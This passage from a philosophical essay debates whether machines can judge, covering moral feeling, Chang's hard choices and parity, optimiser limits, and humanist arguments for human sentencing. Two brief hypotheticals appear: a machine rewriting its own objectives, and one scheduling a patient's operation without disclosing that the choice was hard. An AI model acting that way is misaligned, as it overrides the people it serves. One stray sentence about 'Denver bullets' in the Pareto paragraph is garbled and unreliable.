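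If the third premise means that decisions made without human understanding turn out worse, experiments bear on it. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, found that symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more in people who used a therapy chatbot for four weeks than in people on a waiting list. The trial did not compare the chatbot with human therapists, so it can't show that human experience adds nothing. But a system that has never lived a human life can apparently help. One reason may be that it has learned from what many people have written about their lives. Human therapists also rely on second-hand knowledge, since many who treat the bereaved have never lost a husband or wife.

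Even a much better result would not refute Weizenbaum's moral claim. He thought that people in despair deserve the attention of someone who knows what despair is, and a symptom questionnaire doesn't measure whether they received that attention.

### Moral feeling

Schönecker bases his own argument on a part of Kant's ethics that readers often overlook. Kant thought that reason tells people what their duties are. But on Schönecker's reading, he also thought that people know these duties bind them only through a feeling of respect. From this Schönecker argues:

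- Beings who can be tempted to do wrong grasp that duty binds them only through moral feeling.
- Computers feel nothing.
- So computers cannot grasp that duty binds them, and cannot have practical reason.

The claim that machines calculate but do not judge is about what practical reason is. Schönecker accepts that a machine might be able to run Kant's test of whether everyone could act on a given principle, and that it could act in accordance with duty. He denies that it could act *from* duty. Kant illustrated the difference with a shopkeeper who acts in accordance with duty by charging everyone a fair price, but does so because honesty is good for business.

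Schönecker supports the second premise with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, so the physical facts seem to have left something out. Mary's case doesn't support Schönecker's claim that there is nothing it is like to be a computer. If physical facts never reveal what an experience is like, even complete knowledge of how a computer works can't show that it has no experiences. Schönecker grants that if minds evolved out of matter, they could in principle arise in computers. He thinks this very unlikely because even a single living cell is far more complex than a computer, but he doesn't say how much complexity would be enough for a mind.

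Schönecker himself raises a difficulty for the first premise. Kant described holy beings, such as God, who are never tempted and so never experience duty as a constraint. They act well without the feeling of respect, and a machine that always followed moral rules might seem to resemble them. Schönecker replies that holy beings have a will and computers do not, because willing is always directed at something and the states of a computer are not. His reply makes the case against machines depend on whether a machine can want or intend anything, rather than on whether it can feel.

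### Moral agents without consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that something could have intentions, including moral ones, without feeling anything. She defines a moral agent, roughly, as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. By consciousness she means felt experience, such as how pain feels. She agrees that a moral agent needs information to be available for reasoning and memory, but holds that this does not require feeling.

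Semler goes through the capacities that moral agents need and asks whether each requires consciousness. To act on purpose, an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions, and people have many of these without feeling anything. Someone can believe all day that Switzerland is a country without having any experience that goes with the belief. People also think about one another's pain without feeling it, although pain seems a harder case because the concept includes how pain feels. Semler holds that an agent could work out its obligations from knowing that pain is bad, how it affects others, and that they want to avoid it.

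Moral agents also have to respond to moral reasons. Suppose the quick way home would injure a bystander. An agent that takes the longer way for that reason, and would have taken the quick way if it had been safe, has responded to a moral reason, whether or not it felt any urge to protect the bystander. Finally, moral agents need some understanding of why things are wrong. Semler takes this understanding to consist of abilities such as following an explanation, putting it into one's own words and applying it to a similar case. None of these abilities seems to require feeling.

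Some philosophers argue that morality requires empathy. They point to psychopaths, who can often work out what other people feel but don't share the feeling. Semler answers that psychopaths may understand morality and simply be bad moral agents. Even if that is right, a machine that understood morality but had no motive to act on it could be as dangerous as one that didn't understand it at all.

Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions about responsibility. In *Responsibility and Consciousness*, King and Carruthers (2022) argue that consciousness is relevant to moral responsibility but not necessary for it. According to *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (Madva 2019), Neil Levy thinks that only the availability of information matters to responsibility.

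In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that today's language models and systems trained by reinforcement learning have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. She also says that they show only minimal moral competence. The second claim is partly about performance, so newer systems could overturn it.

### Whether a machine needs something at stake

Functionalists define mental states by what causes them and what they lead to. They reply to the critics that caring whether a belief is true means checking it, noticing signs that it is wrong and changing plans that depend on it. On this view, a machine that did all of this would care, and would meet Smith's requirement. If critics say that the machine only behaves as if it cared, functionalists can ask how the critics know that other people do more.

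Critics can reply to functionalists that caring affects what people do in situations nobody prepared them for. A nurse who cares about her patients will notice that a ward has gone strangely quiet, though no one told her to listen for it. A machine with nothing at stake may learn to do what caring people do in familiar cases and then fail in unfamiliar ones. A machine that failed in this way would not count as caring even by functionalist standards, because its internal states would play only part of the role that caring plays in people.

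This is another claim about performance. To test it, researchers would need to put systems and people in the same situations, ones that could not have been in the systems' training, and measure how much worse each did than in familiar cases. The instructions should also leave out the important fact. For example, a tester might ask a system to book a hall for a lecture and put the news of the speaker's death in the twentieth email it has to read. The system would be making the cook's mistake if it went on comparing prices after reading that email.

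Driverless cars offer a test outside the laboratory. Hasselberger and Lott mention rare events such as a sudden storm that washes out the road and people directing traffic by hand. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities and have to cope with such events, so researchers can compare their record with that of human drivers on similar roads. The comparison is imperfect because companies can use each failure to improve the next version, so a situation that was unfamiliar last year may be familiar now.

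Failures alone would not show that machines fail because they have nothing at stake, since they may only lack practice. If more varied training made the failures disappear, machines would evidently not need a stake to do well. If machines kept improving at set tasks but still failed to notice when a task had stopped mattering, the critics would have a good case. They would also have to explain what kind of stake is necessary. It can't be a risk to one's own life, because surgeons can care about their patients without facing that risk.

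### If machines perform well without judging

If machines pass all these tests, the claim that they still do not judge may matter very little to a patient who only wants advice. The patient can compare a recommendation with the survival figures and with how they want to spend the time they have left. They can use a good textbook in the same way without asking whether it judges.

The claim has practical consequences for those who design and run the systems. Nagl (2022), in *Digital Technology*, says that algorithms carry out what Kant called imperatives of skill, which specify how to achieve an end, whether it is a physician's aim of curing someone or a poisoner's aim of killing him. People therefore have to keep assessing what a program is for, however well it works. Hasselberger and Lott warn engineers against planning to build a machine with human-level intelligence first and add the right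 values afterwards. If practical intelligence already includes a sense of what matters, the machine would have some values before anyone tried to add the right ones.

The claim matters most when a machine makes the decision itself. Semler argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to AI systems, even if their outputs are reliable and accurate, because this replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. A housing officer who decides to evict a family has weighed reasons, and the family can ask her to defend them. If a system decides, then on Semler's view nobody has weighed the reasons for evicting this family. The manager who bought the system acted only on reasons for using it. How much this should count is less clear. If the system made half as many wrongful evictions, many tenants would prefer it, and anyone who agreed with Semler would have to tell the families it would have spared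 why they should lose their homes to a person's mistake.

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler imagines future systems that are not conscious but do act from morality, rather than merely following moral rules or imitating moral agents. Her objection about mere behaviour would not apply to them, but she argues in her thesis that their lack of consciousness would still keep them from playing certain roles in the moral community. Making amends may be one such role, because a system that had evicted the wrong family could not feel sorry, even if it admitted the error, explained it and gave them back their home.

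## Hard choices and the argument that only a person can settle them

Critics such as Smith and Semler argue that machines lack something that judgement requires. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues instead that in some choices, nothing about the options favours one over the other until somebody commits to one. Even a machine that knew everything about the options could not find the right answer in such a case, because there is no right answer before somebody commits.

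### The small-improvement argument

In a hard choice, as Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, describes it, each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, mentions the choice between a career in law and one in graphic design. Suppose a student faces this choice. Law would pay more, and design would interest her more. She has found out all she can about both and judges that neither would be the better career for her. Then the law firm raises its offer by $1,000 a year. She is glad of the raise, but it doesn't settle anything. Chang's argument runs as follows:

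1. Law is neither better nor worse than design.
2. Law with the extra $1,000 is better than law without it.
3. Law with the extra $1,000 is still not better than design.
4. If law and design had been equally good, anything better than law would also have been better than design.
5. So law and design are not equally good, and neither is better.

If two options are equally good, a slight improvement to one makes it the better option. Yet a $1,000 raise does not settle the student's choice. If that seems too little for her to notice, the firm can offer more, as long as the raise clearly improves the job and still leaves her undecided. Chang cites experiments by Messerli and Reuter which suggest that people do make judgements of this kind.

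### Why one number per option is not enough

Economists and AI engineers often represent what someone values with a utility function, u, which gives every option a number. One option is better than another exactly when its number is higher. Because neither of the student's careers is better, they must have the same number. Because the raise improves law, law with the raise must have a higher one:

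u(law + $1,000) > u(law) = u(design)

So the function ranks law with the raise above design, and the student does not. Choosing different numbers can't help, because the same reasoning applies to them.

A looser rule, under which one option counts as better only if its number is more than 10 points higher, might seem to solve the problem. Law could then score 0, design 8 and law with the raise 12. The raise makes law better, but design is within 10 points of both versions, so the student's judgements all fit.

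The looser rule fails if an extra $1,000 from a design studio doesn't settle the choice either. Law with the raise scores over 10 points more than law without it, but at most 10 more than design, so law must score lower than design. The same reasoning about the studio's offer shows that design must score lower than law, and no set of numbers can satisfy both conditions.

### Parity and the other explanations

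Chang concludes that options can be on a par, as well as better, worse or equally good, and that the student's careers are on a par. Such options differ greatly in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall, much as two essays can both deserve a B when one is original but messy and the other is careful but dull. Unlike equality, parity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Law with the raise and law without it are both on a par with design, but law with the raise is better than law without it.

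Other philosophers explain hard choices differently, most simply by saying that one career is better and the student doesn't know which. Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems impossible. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and asks only which tastes better to her right now, a question on which she has the final say. She may find that neither tastes better, and that whipped cream improves the pie without making it tastier than the sorbet.

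The dessert case shows that a choice can be hard even when we know everything about the options. With careers, we don't know much of what will happen over the following decades. Chang accepts this, and argues only that ignorance need not be what makes the choice hard. An advisory system that predicted how each career would go might therefore make many apparently hard choices easy, but if Chang is right, some would still be hard.

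Another explanation is that the options can't be compared at all. Chang objects that people choose between careers for reasons, which they couldn't do if the careers couldn't be compared. The philosopher Joseph Raz thinks people can choose rationally between options that can't be compared, because wanting one of them can justify taking it. Chang answers that if wanting an option counts in its favour, the comparison should already have included that desire.

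### Commitment

Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can give herself a new reason to choose one. Chang distinguishes reasons that come from outside the will, such as the salary or the interest of the work, from reasons that a person creates by an act of will. If the student commits to design, she puts herself behind some feature of it, such as the interest of the work. The facts about design stay the same, but that feature now counts for more in her life, and design may become the career she has most reason to choose.

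People do something similar, Chang says, when they commit to a partner or a cause. Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and the person can later withdraw it. Reasons that the will doesn't create come first, so nobody can make murder reasonable by committing to it. Within the limits those reasons set, people's commitments make them the particular people they are.

The student could also drift, which means choosing an option on purpose, perhaps because it is the easiest or will please her parents, without putting herself behind it. Chang considers drifting rational, because neither option is worse than the other. But a student who drifted into law has no more reason than before to prefer it to design, so if a studio later offers her a job, she faces the same hard choice again.

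Chang holds that only an actual commitment creates a reason, so a machine that enrolled the student in design school because it had perfectly predicted the student's commitment would be acting on a reason that did not yet exist. Consent works in a similar way. A surgeon who knows for certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because the patient's agreement is what permits the surgeon to operate.

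### A machine that stops at hard choices

Chang thinks that machines will make more and more choices for people whatever governments do. She concludes that engineers should build them to recognise hard choices, not that people should keep machines away from such decisions. *Aligning AI with Human Values* (Chang, 2025), a workshop draft, sketches a design based on this idea.

The system would work with values directly. Chang blames many failures of existing systems on measurable stand-ins for what people care about. Amazon, for example, wanted software to find the best applicants but trained it to look for people like those it had already hired, who were mostly men. The software marked down CVs that mentioned women's clubs. Chang would instead give a system judgements of value, such as reliable colleagues' judgement that an applicant is productive or works well in a team.

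A system built to choose between two options can usually recommend the first, recommend the second or call it a tie. Chang's system could also report a hard choice. Suppose it ranks two applicants, Arun and Bing, above all the others. Arun is more productive, and Bing is more creative and a better colleague. The system reports that they are on a par and passes the decision to the hiring committee. If the committee commits the firm to productivity, the system gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead and uses the new weight for later applicants. If the committee drifts towards Arun without making that commitment, the system records the choice and leaves the weights unchanged.

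Chang uses the same example to show what goes wrong when there is no real commitment. Suppose the committee tells the system that it has committed to productivity when it hasn't. The choice between two later applicants, Charlie and Delicia, would have been a hard one by the committee's actual values. But the system ranks Charlie first because he is slightly more productive, and nobody on the committee learns that there was anything to decide. A system that relied on predicted commitments would make the same mistake.

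The first part of the design is less convincing than the second. A colleague's opinion that Arun is productive can be as biased as Amazon's hiring records, and a computer receives either one as data. Chang replies that the system would process what the colleague judged to be true, and treat the colleague's words only as evidence of it. She does not explain how software could separate the judgement from the words. But engineers could add a "hard choice" answer to an ordinary system without solving that problem. Chang says that the mathematics might be useful even if she is wrong about parity.

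The design would make some systems slow, and she accepts that AI is less suitable for fields full of hard choices. Busy officials might not think carefully about the cases that reached them, but that concern applies to human oversight in general.

### Why optimisers miss hard choices

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) distinguishes two problems for AI agents. The identification problem is that they can't recognise a hard choice. The resolution problem is that even if they could recognise one, they couldn't settle it as a person can. Wang calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal. This definition leaves open whether Chang is right to call such options on a par.

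The identification problem comes from the way engineers combine several objectives. The planning software in a self-driving car typically scores each possible path for safety, comfort and progress, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in tests. A system choosing the student's career in this way might use two objectives, pay and interest:

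score = w × pay + (1 − w) × interest

The table gives made-up scores for three careers and shows what happens as w, the weight on pay, changes. The extra $1,000 adds 0.1 to the pay score.

| Option | Pay | Interest | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 4 | 5.60 | 6.00 | 6.40 |
| Law + $1,000 | 8.1 | 4 | 5.64 | 6.05 | 6.46 |
| Design | 4 | 8 | 6.40 | 6.00 | 5.60 |
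| Dull office job | 8.2 | 1 | 3.88 | 4.60 | 5.32 |

With w at 0.4 the system chooses design, and with w at 0.6 it chooses law. Law and design tie only when w is exactly 0.5, and then the extra $1,000 breaks the tie. No value of w gives the student's own answer, which is that the choice is open both before and after the raise, so training the system to find a better weight would not help.

Engineers sometimes avoid weights and ask only which options are Pareto optimal, meaning that they can't be improved on in one respect without a loss in another. Eight of the Denver bullets meet this standard. Law and design both pass the test, but so does the dull office job, because it pays the most. The student would turn that job down without hesitation, and it scores below law at all three weights. Wang's own example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option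 beats the other in every respect, but nobody finds the choice hard. The Pareto test also doesn't distinguish a hard choice from an exact tie, since tied options can pass it too.

People can still use the test to find out where they have to decide. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of rules for sharing out donated livers in the United States. Sharing over longer distances makes access fairer between regions, but the extra transport can damage the organs. The researchers discarded every rule that another rule beat on every measure and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once policymakers pick a rule, however, it ranks the patients for every liver and doesn't mark the cases in which the ranking depends on how they made that trade-off.

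Watching what people choose doesn't solve the problem either. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and formed a preference by thinking it over. Wang points out that the record of her choice looks the same in all three cases. A system that learns from such records will therefore infer preferences that people never had.

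### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, draws a stronger conclusion. His argument is roughly this:

- Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good or bad about a result to one number.
- A single number cannot represent options on a par.
- So AI cannot resolve hard choices, however capable it becomes.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, once described the company's aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Goodman replies that solving intelligence would not solve hard choices.

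Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose 60% of the men who apply for a job are suited to it and 40% of the women are. An algorithm that knows nothing else gives every man a score of 60% and every woman 40%. The scores are accurate for each group, which meets one definition of fairness. But a suited woman gets a lower score than an equally suited man, which violates another. Jon Kleinberg, who also worked on the bail study, proved with different colleagues that no scores can meet both definitions unless the groups have the same share of suited people or the algorithm predicts perfectly. Goodman concludes that the definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one.

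The proof shows only that people must give something up whichever definition they choose. The same is true of choosing between law and the dull office job, which pays more but is clearly worse. One definition may be better for hiring and another for bail. To show that two definitions are on a par, Goodman would need a small-improvement argument about them, and he doesn't give one.

The inference from how a system is trained to how it chooses is also doubtful, because a number that measures how well the system is learning need not be a score that it gives to each career. Engineers could train a system to label choices "first is better", "second is better", "equal" or "hard", and reward each correct label with a single number. Wang accepts that this could work in principle. The obstacle would be finding enough correct labels, because few people can reliably distinguish a hard choice from a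 tie or from their own uncertainty.

Wang also notes that Goodman wrote before ChatGPT, and that chatbots can call a choice hard and explain the reasons for each side. In Wang's view this is only role-play, since a chatbot isn't weighing objectives of its own. But many of today's agents are language models that use software tools, and they book travel or write code without adding up weighted scores for each option. Wang concedes that the argument about optimisers may not apply directly to them. For these agents, the claim that none can identify a hard choice therefore depends on a view about what counts as really choosing. A student who wanted to know whether her choice was hard might be satisfied with a correct answer, whether or not the agent was really choosing.

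### Using many sets of weights

Even an optimiser might recognise hard choices if it used several sets of weights at once. Wang suggests giving an agent many slightly different scoring functions, each representing a reasonable way to trade off the objectives. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury. The agent prefers an option if every function scores it highest, is indifferent if every function scores the options equally, and reports a hard choice if the functions rank the options differently.

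An agent can use the three columns of scores in the table together, preferring one option to another only when all three columns rank it higher. The columns rank law and design differently both before and after the raise, so the agent passes the small-improvement test. All three rank the dull office job below law. If each $1,000 adds 0.1 to the score for pay, a raise of more than $20,000 puts law ahead of design in all three columns. The proof that one utility function can't represent the student's judgements therefore doesn't show that mathematics can't, because a set of functions can represent them, and a computer can store a set as easily as a single function.

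Wang has explored this idea but has not tested it. Somebody would also have to choose the set of weights. If the weights on pay ran from 0.3 to 0.7, the agent would classify the choice as easy only if the student got a raise of more than $53,000. Nothing in the method determines which range is right, so choosing one might itself be a hard choice.

### Whether hard choices are only vague

A set of rankings also fits the rival explanation in Elson's *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, which takes hard choices to be cases of vagueness. Some men are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, because our use of the word "tall" doesn't fix an exact height. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that law is better than design. Many complete rankings are candidates, some with law first and others with design first, and nothing makes any one of them correct. On this view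 there is no fourth relation, and people need no special power to create reasons.

Elson mainly criticises an argument that Chang bases on how people deliberate. People who decide that two houses are exactly equal can toss a coin. When neither house is better but the two are not equal either, people often keep deliberating, and this seems reasonable even if they know all the relevant facts. Chang explains this by saying that deliberation can create reasons as well as discover them.

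Elson replies that deliberating can be useful or a waste of effort whether or not a choice is hard. After finding what looked like the best travel insurance, he kept searching, then bought that policy and was reassured. A prisoner who must wait an hour to carry out an escape plan can sensibly keep thinking about it, even if he is certain that the plan is best. But nobody should agonise over whether to buy the riper or the bigger bunch of bananas. These examples considerably weaken the argument from deliberation, but not the small-improvement argument, since Elson accepts that hard choices exist and disputes only what they are.

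The dispute affects what a machine should do when it finds a hard choice. Elson thinks that if the choice is vague, either option is acceptable, because no critic could truthfully say that the person should definitely have taken the other. A machine could then pick one without making a mistake. Chang agrees that people may settle vague cases arbitrarily, for instance by stipulating what counts as tall, and uses this to argue that hard choices are not vague. She says a court choosing between two foster homes can't settle the matter by stipulating what "the child's best interests" means.

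Her example is powerful, but people may dislike tossing a coin over a child for other reasons. They may fear that they have missed something, or think that the child deserves a decision that somebody can explain. Neither worry depends on the options being on a par. In trivial cases, tossing a coin seems acceptable. Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing one to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, but Chang holds that the options themselves never make a coin toss permissible in a hard choice, though being in a hurry might.

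### Whether a machine could commit

If Chang is right that hard choices call for commitment, a machine might commit on its own behalf. Wang's resolution problem is that no known system can do this as people do. To resolve a choice, an agent must form a preference through deliberation that changes its own priorities, so a random pick doesn't count. Some systems can adjust their own objectives, but they use methods that people designed for human purposes.

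This may be a fact about present technology more than a barrier. People don't choose the brain or upbringing with which they start to revise their priorities, either. Wang replies that people's revisions, unlike a machine's, usually serve no designer's purposes. That difference concerns where the ability comes from and doesn't show that a machine could never have it. Wang's stronger point is that people might not want a machine that can rewrite its objectives, because it might adopt dangerous ones and would be harder to understand.

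Even a machine that could commit might not help the student. If her best friend commits to design, that gives only the friend a reason to become a designer. A machine's commitment would likewise seem to give the student no reason to become one.

But Chang also accepts that a hiring committee can commit on behalf of a firm, so people can evidently make commitments that count for others. If a firm's owners authorised a machine to commit in the committee's place, Chang would need another reason to say that the machine's commitments didn't count. She holds that the power to commit is central to human agency and that machines can't replace it, but her argument that commitments must be actual doesn't establish this. It rules out only predicted commitments, whether a person or a machine makes the prediction. Her case is therefore stronger for decisions about a person's own life than for decisions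 that institutions make about other people.

### A limit on whose choice it is

If Chang is right about personal choices, the limit on machines is narrower than Goodman suggests. The patient deciding whether to have a risky operation may find it on a par with two certain years of life, so raising the chance of success from 60% to 61% would not settle the choice. Without committing to either option, a machine could still predict and advise better than the surgeon, and it might also be better at recognising that the choice is hard, where a confident surgeon would recommend one option as if it were plainly correct.

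Chang's view changes what counts as an error. Formulas could beat the judges they copied because most of the judges' inconsistency was noise. But Chang points out that when two courts place similar children in different kinds of foster home, the difference may not be noise, because both placements may be on a par. If so, a system that made every court choose alike would be more consistent but no more accurate.

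Chang's view also does not forbid people to let machines choose, though Goodman calls it unconscionable to delegate a choice that commits people to a view of what matters. Drifting is rational on Chang's account, so the patient could drift into whatever the machine suggests, just as the student could drift into law to please her parents. Whether people lose something valuable by drifting through their most important decisions is a question for humanists. If the machine instead scheduled the operation without telling the patient that the choice was hard, the patient would have no chance to commit, even if the machine had correctly predicted what they would have chosen.

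## The humanist case for keeping some decisions in human hands

Humanists think a patient who passively accepts whatever a machine suggests may lose something by not taking part in the decision, even if the patient does well. They can grant that machines would choose better treatments, hire better staff and pass fairer sentences, but they then have to explain what else matters in a decision and how many extra mistakes it justifies.

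### Against maximising preferences

The philosopher John Tasioulas has developed this position most fully. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he opposes the view that the right act is whichever one best satisfies people's preferences, added up over everyone. He thinks this view is common among AI researchers and economists, and his main example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. If the view were correct, deciding well would consist of predicting and optimising, and the best predictor should usually decide.

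Tasioulas objects that adding up preferences can justify sacrificing a few people to please many. He imagines Romans who enjoy watching lions eat Christians. If each of 50,000 spectators gains 1 unit of satisfaction and each of ten Christians loses 1,000, total satisfaction rises by 40,000 units. People's preferences may also rest on prejudice or false information, and oppressed people may have learned to want very little. Somebody therefore has to ask what people *should* prefer, and nobody can find that out by counting their actual preferences. Tasioulas does not try to refute every improved version of the approach that philosophers defend, but he complains that its followers in AI treat it as obvious.

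Tasioulas replaces a single total with many values that don't reduce to one another, such as friendship, understanding, justice and mercy. On this view, researchers who treat bail as a prediction about whether the defendant will abscond or reoffend leave out things a good bail decision should consider, including the gravity of the charge and what jail would do to the defendant's children. Like Chang, Tasioulas concludes that some of the variation between judges may not be error. But a machine can weigh several values too, so the fact that there are many values doesn't by itself show that a person should decide.

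Tasioulas's second point is that procedures matter as well as results. Someone who might have cancer wants the most accurate diagnosis and may not care whether a doctor or a program makes it, but someone facing prison may care a great deal about who passes sentence, even if a machine would be less biased. Those who aim to maximise the satisfaction of preferences can count the wish for a human judge, but they would have to stop once people got used to machines and no longer minded. Tasioulas thinks the wish responds to something that would matter even then.

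He also thinks that a good life consists largely of doing worthwhile things, rather than ending up satisfied. A government could make everyone content by drugging the water supply, without anyone having to do anything. For the same reason, he doubts that a guaranteed income could make up for the loss of fulfilling work. He applies the point to politics too, where a 2021 poll found that 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI. That might be sensible if the members' only job were to satisfy voters' preferences efficiently. But Tasioulas thinks that citizens who govern themselves also affirm one another's standing as free and equal, which they can't do by receiving good laws from a machine.

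### What a right to a human decision would cover

Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture, asks whether people have a human right to have other people make certain decisions about them. He describes three duties that such a right could place on governments and companies:

- to let people opt out of a machine's decision in advance
- to let people appeal from a machine to a human
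- to keep machines from making the decision at all, whatever the people concerned would prefer.

The law has moved some way towards the first two. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions that machines make alone. In 2022 the White House proposed that Americans should be able to opt out of automated systems "where appropriate". Shany (2025) notes in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* that this proposal has been abandoned. He thinks human dignity could support a right to opt out or to challenge a machine's decision before a person. But he also sees that if a machine diagnoses better than any doctor, patients could argue that their right to health entitles them to be diagnosed by it.

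The right would not cover every decision. Tasioulas thinks automated traffic lights are probably too trivial, and that a man who lets ChatGPT run his love life violates nobody's rights, though he may be unromantic. More plausible candidates are decisions to kill someone, send them to prison, fire them or admit them to a university. Tasioulas leaves the list open because he doesn't think philosophers have special authority to settle it. He says the case for a human decision-maker is stronger when a decision is complex, when reasonable people could reach different conclusions, and when the person affected has much at stake. The right might also be partly a right to live in a society where people make enough of the important decisions. Different countries could then reserve different decisions for humans.

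Explanation is the least secure of the several grounds Tasioulas offers for the right. A defendant should get reasons that show why the sentence is lawful. One program learned to tell wolves from huskies by whether the picture contained snow, and a machine judge might likewise give good answers for a bad reason. But better machines might give proper reasons, and human officials often give none. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese sets out the legal scholar Aziz Huq's point that police rarely have to justify a street stop in writing and that the US Supreme Court usually gives no reason when it refuses to hear a case.

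It is harder for engineers to make a machine answerable for its decisions. A judge can commit herself to upholding the law and take responsibility for each sentence she passes. The people who designed a machine judge are responsible too, but only indirectly and for thousands of cases at once. Tasioulas regards punishment as a form of respect, since we don't punish small children or animals in the same sense. He suggests that the fullest respect requires a sentencer who, like the offender, can be responsible.

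Tasioulas also values the reciprocity between judge and judged. Each can understand the law, be guided by it, and recognise that the other is doing the same. They also share a human life, so a judge who shortens a sentence because the defendant had an abusive childhood may reflect that she could have been the defendant herself. A machine could shorten the sentence by the same number of months, but he thinks the reduction would not mean the same thing.

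The last argument is about self-government. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka builds on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy declines when people stop feeling any real responsibility for their society. Susienka argues that judges who must apply a harsh law to a particular person keep asking whether the law is right. If a machine applied it, the law might stay in force for years without anyone having to face what it does.

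### When the machine errs less often

Suppose human judges and a machine each sentence the same 100 burglars. In each case the law allows a range of reasonable sentences, and only a sentence outside the range counts as an error. The judges make 10 errors and the machine makes 8. Because the range already allows for judges who weigh values differently, humanists can't attribute the gap to reasonable disagreement.

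Susienka argues that even the machine's 92 correct sentences would wrong the people who received them, because the sentences would lack what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which is owed to people simply as people. To give that respect, somebody has to bear the moral weight of the sentence by considering what two years in prison will do to this burglar's life and endorsing the sentence anyway. Susienka also complains that a machine judges people by statistics about others who resemble them. This complaint is weaker, since human judges also rely on earlier cases, and a machine may take in more of the details of the current case.

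How much accuracy the right would cost depends on which form it took. The table uses made-up figures for the 100 burglars.

| Arrangement | Too harsh | Too lenient | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine sentences everyone | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Human judges sentence everyone | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 typical defendants opt for a human judge | 4.3 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Defendants may appeal from the machine to a human | 1 | 9 | 10 |

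In the last row, 20 defendants appeal, including all four whose sentences were too harsh. The human judges correct three of those four, but they also wrongly shorten five sentences that were right. The burglars would reasonably prefer to have the appeal, but it puts other people at risk of harm from burglars who go free too soon. In an essay for Psyche, Huq gives a similar example about school grades. If most of the parents who appeal are wealthy and their children deserved their low grades, human reviewers may raise the grades anyway and leave more errors than before. He wants reviewers to examine how well the whole system performs, not only the cases of people who complain.

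Many people would prefer a compromise in which the machine recommends a sentence and a judge decides. Verfassungsblog's *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (2025) favours this for human rights courts and rejects full automation of their decisions as never appropriate. But Susienka expects judges would seldom overrule the machine. She borrows the phrase "moral crumple zones" from Karen Yeung, who warned that the people supervising such systems could take the blame for something they only partly control. A judge who always agrees with the machine adds little to the decision, and one who sometimes disagrees may bring back the two extra errors unless she can tell which recommendations are wrong.

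### Who pays for the extra mistakes

The main objection to humanism is that somebody has to suffer those errors. To take the hardest case for humanists, suppose that human judges would wrongly give ten burglars in every 100 an extra year in prison, and a machine would do this to eight. Over 10,000 cases, leaving sentencing to the judges would mean an extra year in prison for 200 more people. The number who would have done better with the machine may be larger, because the judges and the machine may wrong different people. If they never wronged the same person, the machine would have correctly treated the ten people in every 100 whom the judges wronged, but wronged eight others.

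It also matters who benefits. Answerability and reciprocity are supposed to benefit all 100 defendants, whereas self-government mainly benefits judges and other citizens. If self-government were the reason for keeping human judges, two burglars would lose a year of their lives so that other people could go on feeling responsible for their courts. That is awkward for humanists who follow Kant in holding that nobody should be used merely as a means.

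According to The Regulatory Review, Huq concludes that people are owed a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. He also doubts that human decisions do more for people's dignity than machine decisions do. In an overloaded court, a defendant may get a hurried judgement from a powerful stranger who dislikes him and discusses his failings in public, and an impersonal machine might spare him that. Huq suspects that people's demand for human review is close to a matter of taste, and that their children won't share it.

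In reply, humanists can point out that some defendants prefer a human judge even when they know that the human might make more errors. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports this preference among offenders she has worked with, though she herself would choose the algorithm. An extra 2% chance of a year in prison averages out to about a week (0.02 × 365 = 7.3 days), and someone who would serve an extra week to have a person judge them isn't obviously being foolish. But of every 100 defendants who took that risk, about two would serve an extra year and the rest would serve no extra time.

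It would be fairer to impose this risk only on people who accept it. American courts already let defendants represent themselves, although most would do better with a lawyer. This supports a right to opt out much better than it supports a ban on machine judges, because a ban would force the risk on the 70 burglars in the table who were content with the machine. When the extra errors are too lenient, even an opt-out puts future victims at risk without their agreement.

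Tasioulas leaves open how much weight a human decision should carry in a given case, and says that reciprocity may lose all its value if the decisions are systematically wrong or the law is grossly unjust. A humanist could therefore accept 2 extra errors in 100 to keep decisions in human hands but refuse 20, while people who think that only the quality of decisions matters would accept none. Tasioulas gives no method for setting the limit, so a court deciding whether to buy the machine has little guidance.

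He also says his case rests partly on what people can hope for from human judges, not only on how judges behave now. That offers little to a defendant who gets four minutes of a tired judge's attention, and it better supports appointing more judges than leaving the current ones overworked. Humanists can reply to Huq's prediction about the next generation that people often get used to losing things that matter. The reply is fair, but it means that surveys showing that defendants are content could never count against the humanist view.

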